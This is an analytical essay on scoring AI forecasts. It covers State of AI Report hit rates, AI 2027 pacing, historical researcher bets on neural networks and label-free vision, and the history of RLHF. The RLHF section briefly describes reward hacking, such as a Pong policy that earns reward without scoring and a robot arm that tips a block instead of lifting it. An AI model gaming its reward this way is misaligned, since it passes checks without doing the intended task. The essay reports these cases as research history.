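A colleague who had given a 30% chance would have a Brier score of 0.09 for the same question, even if that colleague thought the method would never catch on. A Brier score for a single deadline doesn't show whether a forecaster expected adoption later or never. Asking for a probability at each of several deadlines fixes this. If the researcher had added 85% for the end of 2023 and 95% for the end of 2024, the average score over the three deadlines would be about 0.4. Forecasts of 20%, 40% and 60% would have scored 0.12, and forecasts of 2% for every deadline would have scored 0.32, with nearly all of the penalty coming from the last deadline.

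The State of AI Report counts a forecast as a miss if it comes true late. In 2018 it forecast that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies would become an explicit part of the trade war between America and China within a year. It graded that a miss in 2019. Its audit defends the verdict, on the grounds that "a forecast that cannot be wrong on time is not a forecast", even though chips were at the centre of American export controls by 2022.

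That is right for a twelve-month forecast, and for anyone who has to commit money by a certain date. A company that built a chip for the researcher's method, to sell in 2023, could have gone bankrupt before the demand arrived, while a doctoral student who chose the method as a thesis topic in 2020 would have done well. It therefore makes sense to publish both the hit rate at the deadline and the error in years. But late successes need a cut-off date chosen in advance, because otherwise any miss can be excused as early.

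### The record of the State of AI Report

The State of AI Report has one of the few long public records of AI forecasts with a verdict on each. The figures below run up to the 2026 edition, published on 8 October.

| Edition | Graded | Hits | Partials | Misses | Hit rate | With half credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 38% | 44% |
| 2019 | 6 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 67% | 75% |
| 2020 | 8 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 63% | 69% |
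| 2021 | 8 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 50% | 50% |
| 2022 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 56% | 61% |
| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2024 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 50% | 60% |
| 2025 | 10 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 20% | 45% |
| Total | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 48% | 57% |

The forecasters are investors who grade their own forecasts. Benaich founded Air Street Capital, a venture capital firm that backs AI companies, and his co-author until 2022, Ian Hogarth, was also an investor. In *Full Reference for LLMs*, Benaich calls the report independent because no AI vendor or laboratory sponsors it, but a venture capitalist still has an interest in how AI companies fare. The audit does acknowledge that grading takes judgement, and it tells readers to treat the partials "with appropriate suspicion". The hit rate is 48% if all 13 partials count as misses and 67% if they all count as hits.

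Nobody can tell how much skill the 48% hit rate reflects without a starting probability for each forecast. According to the audit, a coin flip is the wrong comparison because most of the forecasts were about unlikely events. Some were, but three of the hits predicted little change: that self-driving cars would remain mostly in research and development (2019), that global AI governance would make little progress beyond voluntary commitments (2023), and that NVIDIA's challengers would fail to weaken its position (2024).

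### What sixteen research forecasts can support

The forecasts closest to training methods are in the report's research category. Of its 16 forecasts from 2018 to 2024, 9 were hits, 2 were partials and 5 were misses. The hit rate was 56%, or 63% if partials get half credit.

So few forecasts leave a wide margin of error. A 95% interval gives the range of underlying hit rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. The Wilson formula, which works better for small samples than the usual textbook one, is:

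[*h* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*h*(1 − *h*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

With *h* = 9/16, *n* = 16 and *z* = 1.96 (the value for a 95% interval), this comes to 0.55 ± 0.22, or about 33% to 77%.

This is enough to reject the idea that the forecasters were almost always right about research, or almost always wrong. It can't show that they were better at research than at other subjects, where 22 of their 43 forecasts from those years were hits (51%). According to the audit, they were better at predicting what the technology and its builders would do than at predicting dealmakers and governments, and hardware was another weak spot. Hardware had 3 hits out of 8, but its interval of 14% to 69% overlaps most of the interval for research. Adding the two research forecasts from 2025, one hit and one partial, brings the research total to 10 out of 18 and hardly changes the hit rate. Narrowing the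 interval to ten points either side would take about 96 forecasts, or roughly 42 years' worth at the report's rate of 16 in seven editions.

Even this interval is too narrow, because the formula assumes that the forecasts are independent and the verdicts beyond dispute.

### Its forecasts about methods and architectures

Eight of the graded forecasts were about training methods, architectures or training tools. One of these, about the software library JAX, comes from outside the research category.

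| Edition | Forecast, shortened | Verdict | Reason on the scorecard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | DeepMind uses reinforcement learning for a breakthrough at the game StarCraft | Hit | Its AlphaStar system beat a leading player 5–0 |
| 2018 | Deep learning continues to dominate discussion, with no major alternative | Partial | "Yes", but unclear how to evaluate |
| 2020 | Attention-based networks achieve the best results in computer vision | Hit | Vision Transformers ranked first on ImageNet, a test of image recognition |
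| 2021 | Transformers replace recurrent networks for learning world models, and the resulting agents beat humans in large, rich games | Hit | Two systems, Gato and IRIS, "make progress in this direction" |
| 2021 | Small hybrids of Transformers and convolutional networks match the best ImageNet score with a tenth of the parameters | Hit | Google's MaxViT "almost matched" it |
| 2021 | JAX grows from 1% to 5% of new code repositories each month | Miss | Still below 1% |
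| 2022 | DeepMind trains a 10-billion-parameter reinforcement learning model that handles several kinds of data | Miss | No public research of this kind |
| 2022 | A leading language model trains on ten times as much data as Chinchilla, a DeepMind model | Hit | GPT-4 reportedly used 13 trillion tokens, against 1.4 trillion |

(A recurrent network processes a sequence one step at a time, a convolutional network scans an image with small filters, and a world model predicts how an environment will respond to an action.)

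That makes five hits, one partial and two misses, but three of the hits are generous. MaxViT scored 89.53% against the leader's 90.88%, but with 475 million parameters against 2.44 billion it was about five times smaller, not ten. The report's definition of a partial covers results like this, which approach a threshold without crossing it. Another hit counts progress toward beating humans at rich games as if it were beating them. The third relies on an unconfirmed figure for GPT-4, which is 9.3 times Chinchilla's data. A strict grader would count only two clear hits out of eight, StarCraft and computer vision.

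None of the eight forecasts was that most leading developers would use a method. The StarCraft forecast was about whether a method would work, and the computer vision forecast was about whether an architecture would win. The two from 2022 would have come true if a single developer had trained a single model. Only the JAX forecast was about a share of users, and it was wrong. Yet Air Street Press noted at the end of 2023 that Google and xAI had used JAX for their main models, Gemini and Grok. Counts of public code give a student's project the same weight as Google's, so a tool can be rare by that measure and still be used to build some of the world's most important models.

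For the 2022 miss about DeepMind, the grader counted the lack of any publication as a "no", so the forecast would also have been graded a miss if DeepMind had trained the model without disclosing it.

### Scoring a scenario by its pace

A hit rate can't be calculated until forecasts reach their deadlines, which may be years away for long-range forecasts. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict. It rates three predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade. The "on track" verdicts are informative, but they can't be included in a hit rate.

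The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) measures how closely reality is tracking the AI 2027 scenario by comparing how fast various quantities moved in each. A multiplier of 1 means reality moved at the same speed as the scenario, and 0.5 means it moved at half the speed, so something that takes six months in the scenario takes a year in reality. In early 2026, the graders estimated that quantitative progress was at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace.

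The individual results varied. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, rose from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025 rather than the predicted June. One measure of coding ability improved at 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on whether the graders used a corrected trajectory or the original graph, which contained an error.

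The method of averaging also affects the result. Averages over categories of prediction ranged from 58% to 66%. Over the 15 individual predictions, the mean was 75% and the median 84%. These figures are higher because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, which was mostly on pace. The graders preferred the category averages because they consider computing power less central to AI progress. That is a fair reason, but another grader could use the same data to defend a figure nearly 20 points higher.

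By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead had raised the estimate to 70–90% (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the rise may come from their dropping the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the disappointing one for SWE-bench. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues concluded in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that on one measure reality was five months ahead of the scenario. The evaluation group METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times), mostly because of help from AI. Less than three months earlier, under the forecasters' most aggressive model, the chance of that much acceleration had been below 4%.

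These figures all measure capability, or the money and hardware behind it, and none depends on which objective, feedback or optimiser a developer used. AI companies could match the scenario's pace exactly while their models kept reasoning in readable text, which would make AI 2027's prediction about neuralese wrong. They could also all switch to neuralese and progress more slowly than in the scenario.

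AI 2027 described some training practices, which the graders assessed in written comments. It said that developers would train models to follow a written specification of their goals and rules. The AI Futures Project conceded that this was already true when the scenario came out. AI 2027 also said that by late 2025 developers would update their models frequently instead of finishing them for good. In support, the graders cited the likelihood that OpenAI had built GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 on the same base model, but they noted that this was a guess by outsiders that OpenAI had not confirmed. One reader, who took "frequently" to mean every day or week, gave the prediction a B or B-minus.

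## Forecasts about neural networks and learning without labels, 1995 to 2020

The State of AI Report's record starts in 2018. For earlier years, the best evidence is a handful of bets between researchers, who had to agree on a claim and a date. They bet on whether people would keep using neural networks and, later, on whether a network could learn to recognise objects from unlabelled pictures. Most other predictions from the period have no deadline, and some are known only from later retellings.

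### The 1995 bets on neural networks

A neural network passes its input through layers of simple calculations. Backpropagation finds the gradients for all the layers. It starts from the error in the output and works backwards, computing how a small change to each parameter would affect that error. AdamW and the other optimisers described earlier need these gradients.

In the 1990s, the main rival to networks trained this way was the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM compares a new input with examples from its training data and learns only how much weight to give each comparison. Because it has only one layer of weights to learn, training reliably finds the best available solution, and mathematicians could prove results about its accuracy. Networks with several layers had no such guarantee.

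Vladimir Vapnik, the leading proponent of SVMs, worked at Bell Labs in a group run by Larry Jackel. Yann LeCun, who built neural networks, was in the same group, as Guyon (2016) recalls in *Data Mining History*, so the two sides had much the same evidence in front of them. In 1995 Vapnik and Jackel made two bets. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of backpropagation, showed the document in a 2012 lecture, *The ups and downs of back propagation*, and paraphrased it as follows:

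- Jackel bet that by 2000 people would understand in theory why big neural networks trained with backpropagation worked well on large datasets. Vapnik bet that they wouldn't, with the proviso that he would also win if he found the explanation himself.
- Vapnik bet that by 2005 nobody would be using big neural networks of that kind.

Hinton concluded that both men were wrong. Jackel's forecast was about theory, so it can't be rated on the adoption scale. What he predicted was at least 12 years overdue by the time of the lecture. In *Yann Response*, a later reply to critics of the field, LeCun said researchers still did not understand neural networks theoretically.

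Vapnik's claim was about adoption, but the word "nobody" made it very hard for him to be right, because a single bank using neural networks could refute it. Banks had been using LeCun's networks to process cheques since the mid-1990s. Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise* quotes an estimate that the networks at one point read more than 10% of cheques deposited in the United States. Hinton also mentions credit card fraud detection as a common use.

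Vapnik was much closer to right about researchers. According to Hinton, most serious machine learning researchers had given up on backpropagation by the late 1990s. Neural networks did not regain favour in computer vision until 2012. Vapnik would probably have won a bet that most machine learning researchers would be using something other than neural networks in 2005, but the same bet for 2015 would have lost.

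Hinton attributes the lost decade to computers that were thousands of times too slow and labelled datasets that were hundreds of times too small. He also says researchers started training with parameters that were too small, so the gradients faded before reaching the early layers. He is speaking in hindsight and has a stake in the method, but his explanation fits what happened when faster hardware and a large labelled dataset arrived. As Hinton describes the two bets, the people who made them didn't name a shortage of computing power or data as the obstacle.

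### Pretraining one layer at a time

In 2006 Hinton and two colleagues published a way round the problem of fading gradients. They trained the first layer by itself to model unlabelled data, then trained the second layer on the first layer's output, and so on up the network. Finally, they trained the whole network on labelled examples. Many researchers came to believe that deep networks needed this layer-by-layer training first.

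The belief appears in papers written at the time. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2014), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, call unsupervised pretraining followed by training on labels "the conventional solution" when labelled data are scarce. That statement describes existing practice and has no named forecaster, deadline or claim about future use, so an error in years cannot be calculated for it.

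By then researchers were already moving away from the conventional solution. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues had trained a large network directly on 1.2 million labelled photographs from the ImageNet collection, and it classified images far more accurately than earlier systems. Girshick and colleagues credit the amount of labelled data and a few changes to the network, such as a simpler function between layers and "dropout", which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. They then also used the ImageNet labels for pretraining.

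Unsupervised learning from images had produced little by comparison. Doersch, Gupta and Efros wrote in *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* (2015) that decades of effort had yet to extract useful information from large collections of full-sized photographs. They knew of one partial exception in the line of work closest to layer-by-layer pretraining. It had used a million processor-hours to discover three kinds of object.

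Pretraining on unlabelled data returned, first on text, but researchers now trained the whole network at once instead of layer by layer. A researcher who predicted in 2008 that "unsupervised pretraining" would be standard in 2025 would therefore have used the right term, but most people then meant layer-by-layer training by it, and that procedure did not return.

### The gelato bet

R-CNN, the system that Girshick and colleagues built, was the first big success of pretraining on one task and fine-tuning on another, according to *"The Revolution Will Not Be Supervised!" (almost) 10 Years Later* (Efros, 2023). Alexei Efros, a computer vision researcher at Berkeley, was surprised that it worked, because the categories in ImageNet were very different from those in PASCAL VOC, the test that R-CNN had done so well on. He wondered whether the labels had helped at all, or whether the network had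 just benefited from seeing more pictures.

On 23 September 2014 Efros bet Jitendra Malik, his colleague and one of R-CNN's inventors, that by 23 September 2015 a method would "match or beat the performance of R-CNN on Pascal VOC detection" without using any extra human annotations, such as ImageNet's labels, for pretraining. If Efros won, Malik would owe him a gelato, one scoop of chocolate and one of vanilla.

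PASCAL VOC asks a system to draw a box around every object from 20 classes, such as cats, buses and chairs, and to name each one. R-CNN was built and run in five steps:

1. Girshick and colleagues trained a network to sort the 1.2 million ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories, using labels that people had supplied.
2. They replaced its output layer with one for the 20 VOC classes plus "background", and continued training on regions cut from the VOC photographs.
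3. Given a new photograph, a separate program proposed about 2,000 regions that might contain an object. The network turned each region into a list of 4,096 numbers.
4. An SVM for each class scored the list. (Vapnik's method and Jackel's were by now parts of the same system.)
5. Where several boxes for the same class overlapped heavily, R-CNN kept the one with the highest score.

A box counts as correct if it has the right class and overlaps the true box enough:

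area that both boxes cover / area that at least one box covers ≥ 0.5

The test then ranks all the boxes for a class by the system's confidence. Average precision, scored from 0 to 100, is high when the correct boxes rank near the top and few objects are missed. The final score is the mean over the 20 classes.

The bet ruled out only the labels in step 1, so a challenger could still use the roughly 5,000 labelled VOC photographs in the later steps. On the 2007 edition of the test, R-CNN scored 54.2. A similar network that started from random parameters and learned only from the VOC photographs scored 40.7. Pretraining on ImageNet therefore added 13.5 points, and Efros was betting that pretraining on unlabelled pictures could add as much.

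### The 2015 result

Efros himself helped build the leading alternative, with Doersch and other colleagues. They took the ImageNet photographs, discarded the labels and cut out pairs of neighbouring patches. The network was trained to predict which of eight positions the second patch occupied relative to the first. Recognising that two patches show a cat's ear and a cat's face, for example, helps in placing the ear above and to the left of the face. On VOC photographs the network got 38.4% of the positions right, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

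The network also learned shortcuts. Camera lenses bend colours by slightly different amounts, which leaves coloured fringes towards the edge of a photograph, and the network used these fringes to predict a patch's position. Doersch and colleagues had to remove some of the colour information so that the network would learn about objects instead.

With this pretraining the detector scored 46.3, so pretraining on unlabelled pictures accounted for about two fifths of the 13.5 points. In a preliminary test, a deeper network scored 53.0, only 1.2 points below R-CNN. Efros conceded, and the paper's acknowledgements thank Malik for "putting gelato on the line".

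How late he was depends on how one reads the bet. A later revision of *Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning by Context Prediction* added results from a better way of rescaling the parameters before fine-tuning. The deeper network now scored 61.7, which beat both R-CNN's published 54.2 and the 58.5 that R-CNN achieved with an extra step for adjusting its boxes. The bet did not restrict the size of the network, so on a literal reading Efros's claim came true a few months after the deadline. But his original question was whether the labels mattered, and they still did, since the same network scored 68.6 when the researchers pretrained it with ImageNet labels.

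### How the gap closed

The fair test compares two copies of the same network, one pretrained with ImageNet labels and the other without them. Several groups published such comparisons over the next four years.

| Pretraining without labels | Score | Score with ImageNet labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of patches, 2015 conference paper | 46.3 | 54.2 | −7.9 |
| Position of patches, revised version | 51.1 | 56.5 | −5.4 |
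| Position of patches, retested in 2016 on VOC 2012 | 49.9 | 56.5 | −6.6 |
| Several tasks combined, 2017 | 70.5 | 74.2 | −3.7 |
| Jigsaw puzzles made from photographs, 2019 | 61.4 | 70.5 | −9.1 |
| Local Aggregation, 2019 | 69.1 | 74.6 | −5.5 |
| Momentum Contrast (MoCo), November 2019 | 74.9 | 74.4 | +0.5 |

The scores in different rows come from different networks and test settings, so only the gaps are worth comparing. The gaps show no steady trend before MoCo, so anyone extrapolating from them in mid-2019 would have had little reason to expect the gap to vanish within months.

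Pathak, Girshick and colleagues (2016) did extrapolate, in *Learning Features by Watching Objects Move*. They trained a network to pick out moving objects, using 1.6 million frames from unlabelled videos. In one test, its accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of frames. They calculated that if that trend continued, the same method would match pretraining on ImageNet with about 27 million frames, 17 times as many as they had used. They did not say when they expected this to happen.

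Parity came by another route. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, used the same 1.28 million ImageNet photographs as the labelled version and changed the training objective. They made two variants of each photograph by cropping, flipping and recolouring it at random. One network turned the first variant into a list of numbers *q*, and a second network turned the other variant into a list *k*₊. A queue held the lists for 65,536 variants of other photographs. Training made this error as small as possible:

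error = −log [ exp(*q*·*k*₊/τ) / Σ exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ/τ) ]

The product *q*·*k* is large when two lists are similar. The sum runs over *k*₊ and everything in the queue, and the constant τ controls how sharply the formula separates near matches from exact ones. The fraction is the probability the network gives the correct match, so the error is the same −log *p* as in next-token prediction, except that the network has to pick out another view of the same photograph instead of the next word.

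The second network was a slow-moving average of the first. Each step set its parameters to 99.9% of their old values plus 0.1% of the first network's, so that the lists in the queue stayed comparable. When He and colleagues instead copied the first network at every step, training failed.

Pretraining on 940 million Instagram pictures instead of ImageNet raised the detection score only from 74.9 to 75.6. This suggests that Pathak and colleagues were wrong to look to more data for the missing points, though it doesn't refute their calculation, which was for a different method.

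A half-point lead on one test would be weak evidence by itself, but MoCo led by 4.2 points on a stricter measure that also rewards precise boxes, and it beat pretraining with labels on seven detection and segmentation tasks. It did worse on at least one other task, assigning a class to every pixel in the VOC photographs. Two other groups reported similar results at about the same time. *Self-Supervised Learning of Pretext-Invariant Representations* (2019) describes a method that beat labelled pretraining on the stricter measures with the same network and photographs. *Data-Efficient Image Recognition with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2019) reports a score of 76.6, against 74.7 for labelled pretraining, although the researchers chose the best network for each method separately.

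Efros's claim had come true on the like-for-like reading, four years and two months late, but this was only level 1 on the scale of adoption. Kaiming He and colleagues wrote that pretraining with labels was still dominant in computer vision. Cost was one reason for developers to wait. *Efficient Visual Pretraining with Contrastive Detection* (Hénaff, Koppula and colleagues, 2021) reported that the best label-free methods still took about ten times as much computation as pretraining with labels. ImageNet's labels had also existed for years, so developers could use them at no extra cost.

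The next prominent vision model, OpenAI's CLIP, was hard to classify under the terms of the bet. OpenAI trained it to match 400 million pictures with their accompanying text and released it in 2021. Air Street Press counts this as self-supervised learning without manual annotation. But people wrote most of the text, and Malik could reasonably have objected that a caption is a human annotation.

### A bet on human labels, 2020 to 2025

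In 2020 an online magazine of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence published a more carefully specified bet. Mike Schaekermann and Christopher Homan predicted that machine learning would rely less on human-labelled data five years later, and Lora Aroyo and Praveen Paritosh bet against them. Schaekermann, Homan and colleagues spent about a year negotiating the terms, partly because "human labelling" was hard to define. A doctor's diagnosis of depression is clearly a human judgement, but it is less clear whether a nurse who types in a blood pressure reading high enough to count as hypertension has labelled the data.

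They agreed to draw 60 papers at random each year from each of three conferences and have one bettor from each side check whether each paper used human-labelled data to train or evaluate a model. Schaekermann and Homan would win if the share of papers that did was lower in 2025 than in 2020 by a statistically significant margin. Otherwise Aroyo and Paritosh would win. The bettors do not appear to have published a result.

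The rule favours Aroyo and Paritosh, because a real fall of five points would usually count as no fall. With 180 papers a year, if 70% of the sample had used human labels in 2020, the figure for 2025 would have to be about 62% or lower to count as a fall.

The rule also does not track how developers train their models. If a team pretrains a model on unlabelled text and then tests it on questions that people have marked, its paper counts as using human labels. Every leading developer could therefore switch to self-supervised pretraining without changing the result. The rule would also miss changes in how much labelling each project needs, because it counts a paper with a hundred labels the same as one with a million.

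### Scoring the bets

| Claim | Deadline | Level of adoption it required | Outcome at the deadline | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackel: theory explains why big neural networks work | 2000 | None | Miss | At least 12, by Hinton's verdict in 2012 |
| Vapnik: nobody uses such networks | 2005 | No use at all | Miss | At least 21, since developers still use them |
| Efros: a label-free method matches R-CNN | September 2015 | Level 1 | Miss | A few months on the literal reading, about 4 like for like |
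| Schaekermann and Homan: fewer papers use human labels | 2025 | None | No published result | Unknown |

Counting only the bettors who predicted a change is more useful than counting both sides, which would always give a hit rate of 50%. All three settled predictions of change failed at the deadline. This is a hint at most, because by the Wilson formula no hits in three attempts is compatible with an underlying hit rate anywhere from 0% to 56%. The sample is also selected, since it contains only memorable bets.

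None of the four claims was a forecast that most leading developers would adopt a method. Efros came closest to naming a change that later mattered, but a single laboratory result would have been enough to make his claim true.

### Direction and route

Broader predictions from these years did better, mainly because they were harder to get wrong. The best known is LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake. Kovashka (2024) quotes a version in the lecture slides *Self-supervised Learning* in which self-supervised learning is the cake, supervised learning is the icing and reinforcement learning is the cherry. LeCun first made the comparison in 2016 and adopted the wording "self-supervised" later.

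The change of wording makes the quotation look more far-sighted now than it would have in 2016. At that time, "unsupervised learning" covered many methods that never became standard, including the layer-by-layer pretraining of 2006. The later term is closer to what developers went on to do.

LeCun's comparison has no deadline and mentions no developers, so it can't be scored. It fits the language models of early 2025 well if read loosely as a claim about how developers divide up computation. The 5% figure for DeepSeek's R1 is consistent with the small share the comparison gives to reinforcement learning, the cherry. But the comparison doesn't specify what a model should predict, and LeCun later became a prominent critic of relying on next-word prediction.

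Kovashka's slides also quote both parties to the gelato bet. Efros says the AI revolution "will not be supervised", and Malik calls supervision "the opium of the AI researcher". If Malik held that view in 2014, the two men agreed that labels would become less important and were betting only on when. A survey that asked them only whether this would happen would have missed their disagreement about the date.

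"Transfer learning" was another term broad enough to make a forecast safe. Air Street Press recalls that the 2018 State of AI Report used it for language models that had learned one task and then did well at others, the forerunners of today's models. R-CNN also used transfer learning, but it depended on labelled photographs. A forecaster who backed transfer learning in general would therefore have been right whether or not developers kept using labels. Enthusiasts for automated architecture search backed a more specific method, but developers settled on the Transformer, which people had designed by hand.

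In 2020, Schaekermann and Homan gave four reasons for expecting less human labelling. They expected wearable sensors to collect much of the data that people had been supplying by hand, and researchers to avoid unreliable human judgements. They also thought that engineers disliked collecting labels, and that demand would grow for tasks beyond human ability, such as faster weather forecasts. Their reasons did not include predicting the next word, although GPT and BERT, two language models pretrained on unlabelled text, had been public since 2018.

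Doersch and colleagues came closer than most to the route that label-free learning took. In 2015 they presented their patch task as a visual version of an existing technique for text, in which a model learns about words by predicting their neighbours. They also explained that images would be harder because the same object can appear as a huge variety of pixels, while a word is always spelled in much the same way. This was a good reason to expect label-free learning to succeed on text first. However, they called the prediction task "just a 'pretext'" for learning something useful, to be followed by training on labels. Language models also use the prediction task after pretraining, since they produce their answers by predicting the next word.

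Computer vision later moved towards the methods used for text. In the closing discussion of their 2019 paper, Kaiming He and colleagues suggested combining MoCo with masked auto-encoding, in which a network fills in hidden parts of its input, as BERT does with words. In 2021, Kaiming He and other colleagues published a masked autoencoder for images that didn't use MoCo's matching of photographs. By 2023 Efros called it the current winner among label-free methods for images, but added that it didn't seem to improve with scale. His own group had by then turned 1.68 billion images into 420 billion tokens and trained a model to predict the next token.

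## Forecasts about human feedback and reinforcement learning

When Schaekermann and Homan bet in 2020 that human labelling would decline, language models were already trained mostly on unlabelled text. Human judgement then returned at a later stage of training, when people chose between two answers. The method came from a 2017 experiment with video games and simulated robots. The people who built it, doubted it or hoped to replace it left dated records of what they expected.

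### Learning a reward from comparisons

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, a number that measures how well the model has done. A video game supplies one in its score, but nobody has a formula for a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used people's choices instead of a formula. Their system had two neural networks: a policy, which chose actions, and a reward model, which scored them. Three processes ran side by side:

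1. The policy played a game or moved a simulated robot, and a standard reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted its parameters to earn more of the reward that the reward model predicted.
2. The software picked pairs of clips from this behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and a person chose the better clip in each pair.
3. The reward model's parameters moved towards agreement with all the choices so far.

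The third process turns scores into predicted choices with this formula:

P(person prefers clip A to clip B) = exp(*R*ₐ) / [exp(*R*ₐ) + exp(*R*ᵦ)]

Here *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ are the total predicted rewards for the two clips. If the totals are equal, A has a 50% chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises that to 73%, and a lead of 3 raises it to 95%. The training error is −log of the probability the formula gave the person's choice, the same form of error as in pretraining. For a language model, two answers to one prompt replace the two clips, and each answer gets a single score.

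With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on a set of simulated robot tasks, without access to the true reward. Seven Atari games were harder. After 5,500 comparisons, the method did well on some of them, but on Qbert the policy never learned to beat the first level. Teaching the backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

People had to keep comparing clips throughout training. When the researchers collected comparisons only at the start, one policy for the game Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, so its rallies went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of what counts as good play, so the policy could earn high reward without playing well. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it later limited how far developers could optimize language models with RLHF.

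Christiano and colleagues described their work as a step towards using reinforcement learning for complex real-world tasks, such as having a robot clean a table or scramble an egg. They hoped that learning from preferences would one day be as easy as learning from a programmed reward. They also calculated that training on one Atari game cost about $36 in labour at the American minimum wage and $25 in computing, so cutting the human time further would save little. They named no developer or date, so these statements can't be scored as forecasts. The method did become practical, but in chatbots rather than household robots.

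### Irpan's doubts and his revisions

Alex Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google, published the best-known criticism of the field eight months later. When people asked him whether reinforcement learning could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. Irpan (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet*, gave several reasons:

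- It needed too much data. One of the best systems took 18 million frames, or about 83 hours of play, to reach human-level scores on a typical Atari game that people pick up in minutes.
- Rewards were hard to write. One robot arm earned reward according to the height of a block's bottom face, and it learned to tip the block over instead of lifting it.
- Results were unreliable. On the simple task of balancing a pendulum, three of his ten runs failed, although only the random starting conditions differed.
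- He could find hardly any practical uses. The best examples he had were two projects at Google.

Irpan also described an early attempt with text, in which Salesforce researchers trained a system to write summaries that scored well on ROUGE, an automatic measure of summary quality. The system got the highest score, but its summaries were full of broken sentences, and Salesforce chose a different model. The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* raised the more basic objection that most methods started with no knowledge, like a person learning a board game without being told its aim.

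The 70% figure was about the present, and "ask me again in a few years" has no deadline. But Irpan also listed nine futures he found plausible, and two of them together describe RLHF. In one, developers would use reinforcement learning only to fine-tune a model first trained another way. In the other, the reward would come from human demonstrations or ratings, an idea for which he cited Christiano and colleagues. He gave no probabilities, and the same list included faster hardware and better world models. He deserves credit for identifying both parts of RLHF, but a reader in 2018 could not have told which of the nine futures to expect.

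About two years later, Chen Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that researchers had tackled most of the problems Irpan had raised, partly by learning rewards from preferences. This claim was about what worked in research, which is roughly level 1 on the scale of adoption.

In *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up*, Irpan (2020) wrote that reinforcement learning had improved "a little faster than I expected". He was more impressed by OpenAI's language model GPT-3, but noted that it had no notion of intent. He guessed that changing its training to add intent or agency would be "much, much more difficult than it sounds".

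OpenAI released InstructGPT less than two years later. Irpan (2024) conceded that supervised fine-tuning had been enough for a model to act as if it followed intent. He wrote that he had been right that scale mattered but had misjudged how many new ideas it would take to exploit it. He felt vindicated about the place of reinforcement learning, since he had long told people that it would be applied on top of a model trained by other means. "I got my wish, except I'm not happy about it," he added, because RLHF researchers were telling him that almost any algorithm would work if the preference data were good.

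### From games to ChatGPT

OpenAI researchers, including Christiano, applied the method to language models in 2019 and to summaries in 2020. For the summaries, the reward came from human choices instead of ROUGE, which Salesforce had used. In 2021 OpenAI used the method to train a model that answered questions using a web browser.

InstructGPT followed in 2022 and ChatGPT that November. Raschka (2025), in *The State Of LLMs 2025*, attributes ChatGPT to RLHF with PPO, an algorithm that limits how much the model can change in one update. People disagree about how much the human comparisons contributed. According to *Teaching AI to reason*, GPT became useful only with RLHF. Irpan gives more credit to the supervised fine-tuning that came before it, because a fine-tuned model with 1.5 billion parameters had outperformed an untuned one with 175 billion. ChatGPT's success doesn't show which step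 mattered more, because OpenAI used both.

RLHF reached level 3 with ChatGPT, almost five and a half years after the 2017 paper. The date of level 4 is less certain. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Andrej Karpathy (2025), a founding member of OpenAI, recalls that at the start of 2025 "all labs" used roughly the same sequence of pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. He knows the field well, but he was looking back and did not go through the developers one by one. RLHF probably became standard in 2023 or 2024.

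### What alignment researchers expected next

RLHF works only if people can tell which of two answers is better. That is easy for a short summary and very hard for a long proof or a large program. In 2018, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom had worked on the 2017 paper, published three proposals for extending human judgement to harder tasks.

| Proposal | How it works | Use in leading developers' main models by December 2026 |
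|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two copies of a model argue for different answers, a person picks the winner, and training rewards the winning copy | None documented |
| Amplification | A person answers a hard question by giving parts of it to copies of a model. The model then learns to produce the combined answer by itself, and the cycle repeats | None documented |
| Recursive reward modelling | Models trained on human feedback help people to judge the next, more capable model | Related methods only |

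The published recipes for Tülu 3, R1 and Olmo 3 don't include debate or amplification as a stage. A closed developer could be using either one without disclosing it. The proposals set no deadlines, so they can't be counted as failed forecasts, but there is little evidence that either method had become standard practice by 2026.

Recursive reward modelling has come closest, because models now do much of the judging. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained R1's reward model for helpfulness by having an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare pairs of answers. V3 judged each pair four times, with the order of the answers randomised, and DeepSeek kept 66,000 pairs with a clear verdict. DeepSeek-V4 later graded answers against written criteria. In both cases, though, a model made the judgment itself, whereas in the 2018 proposal models advised a person, who made the decision.

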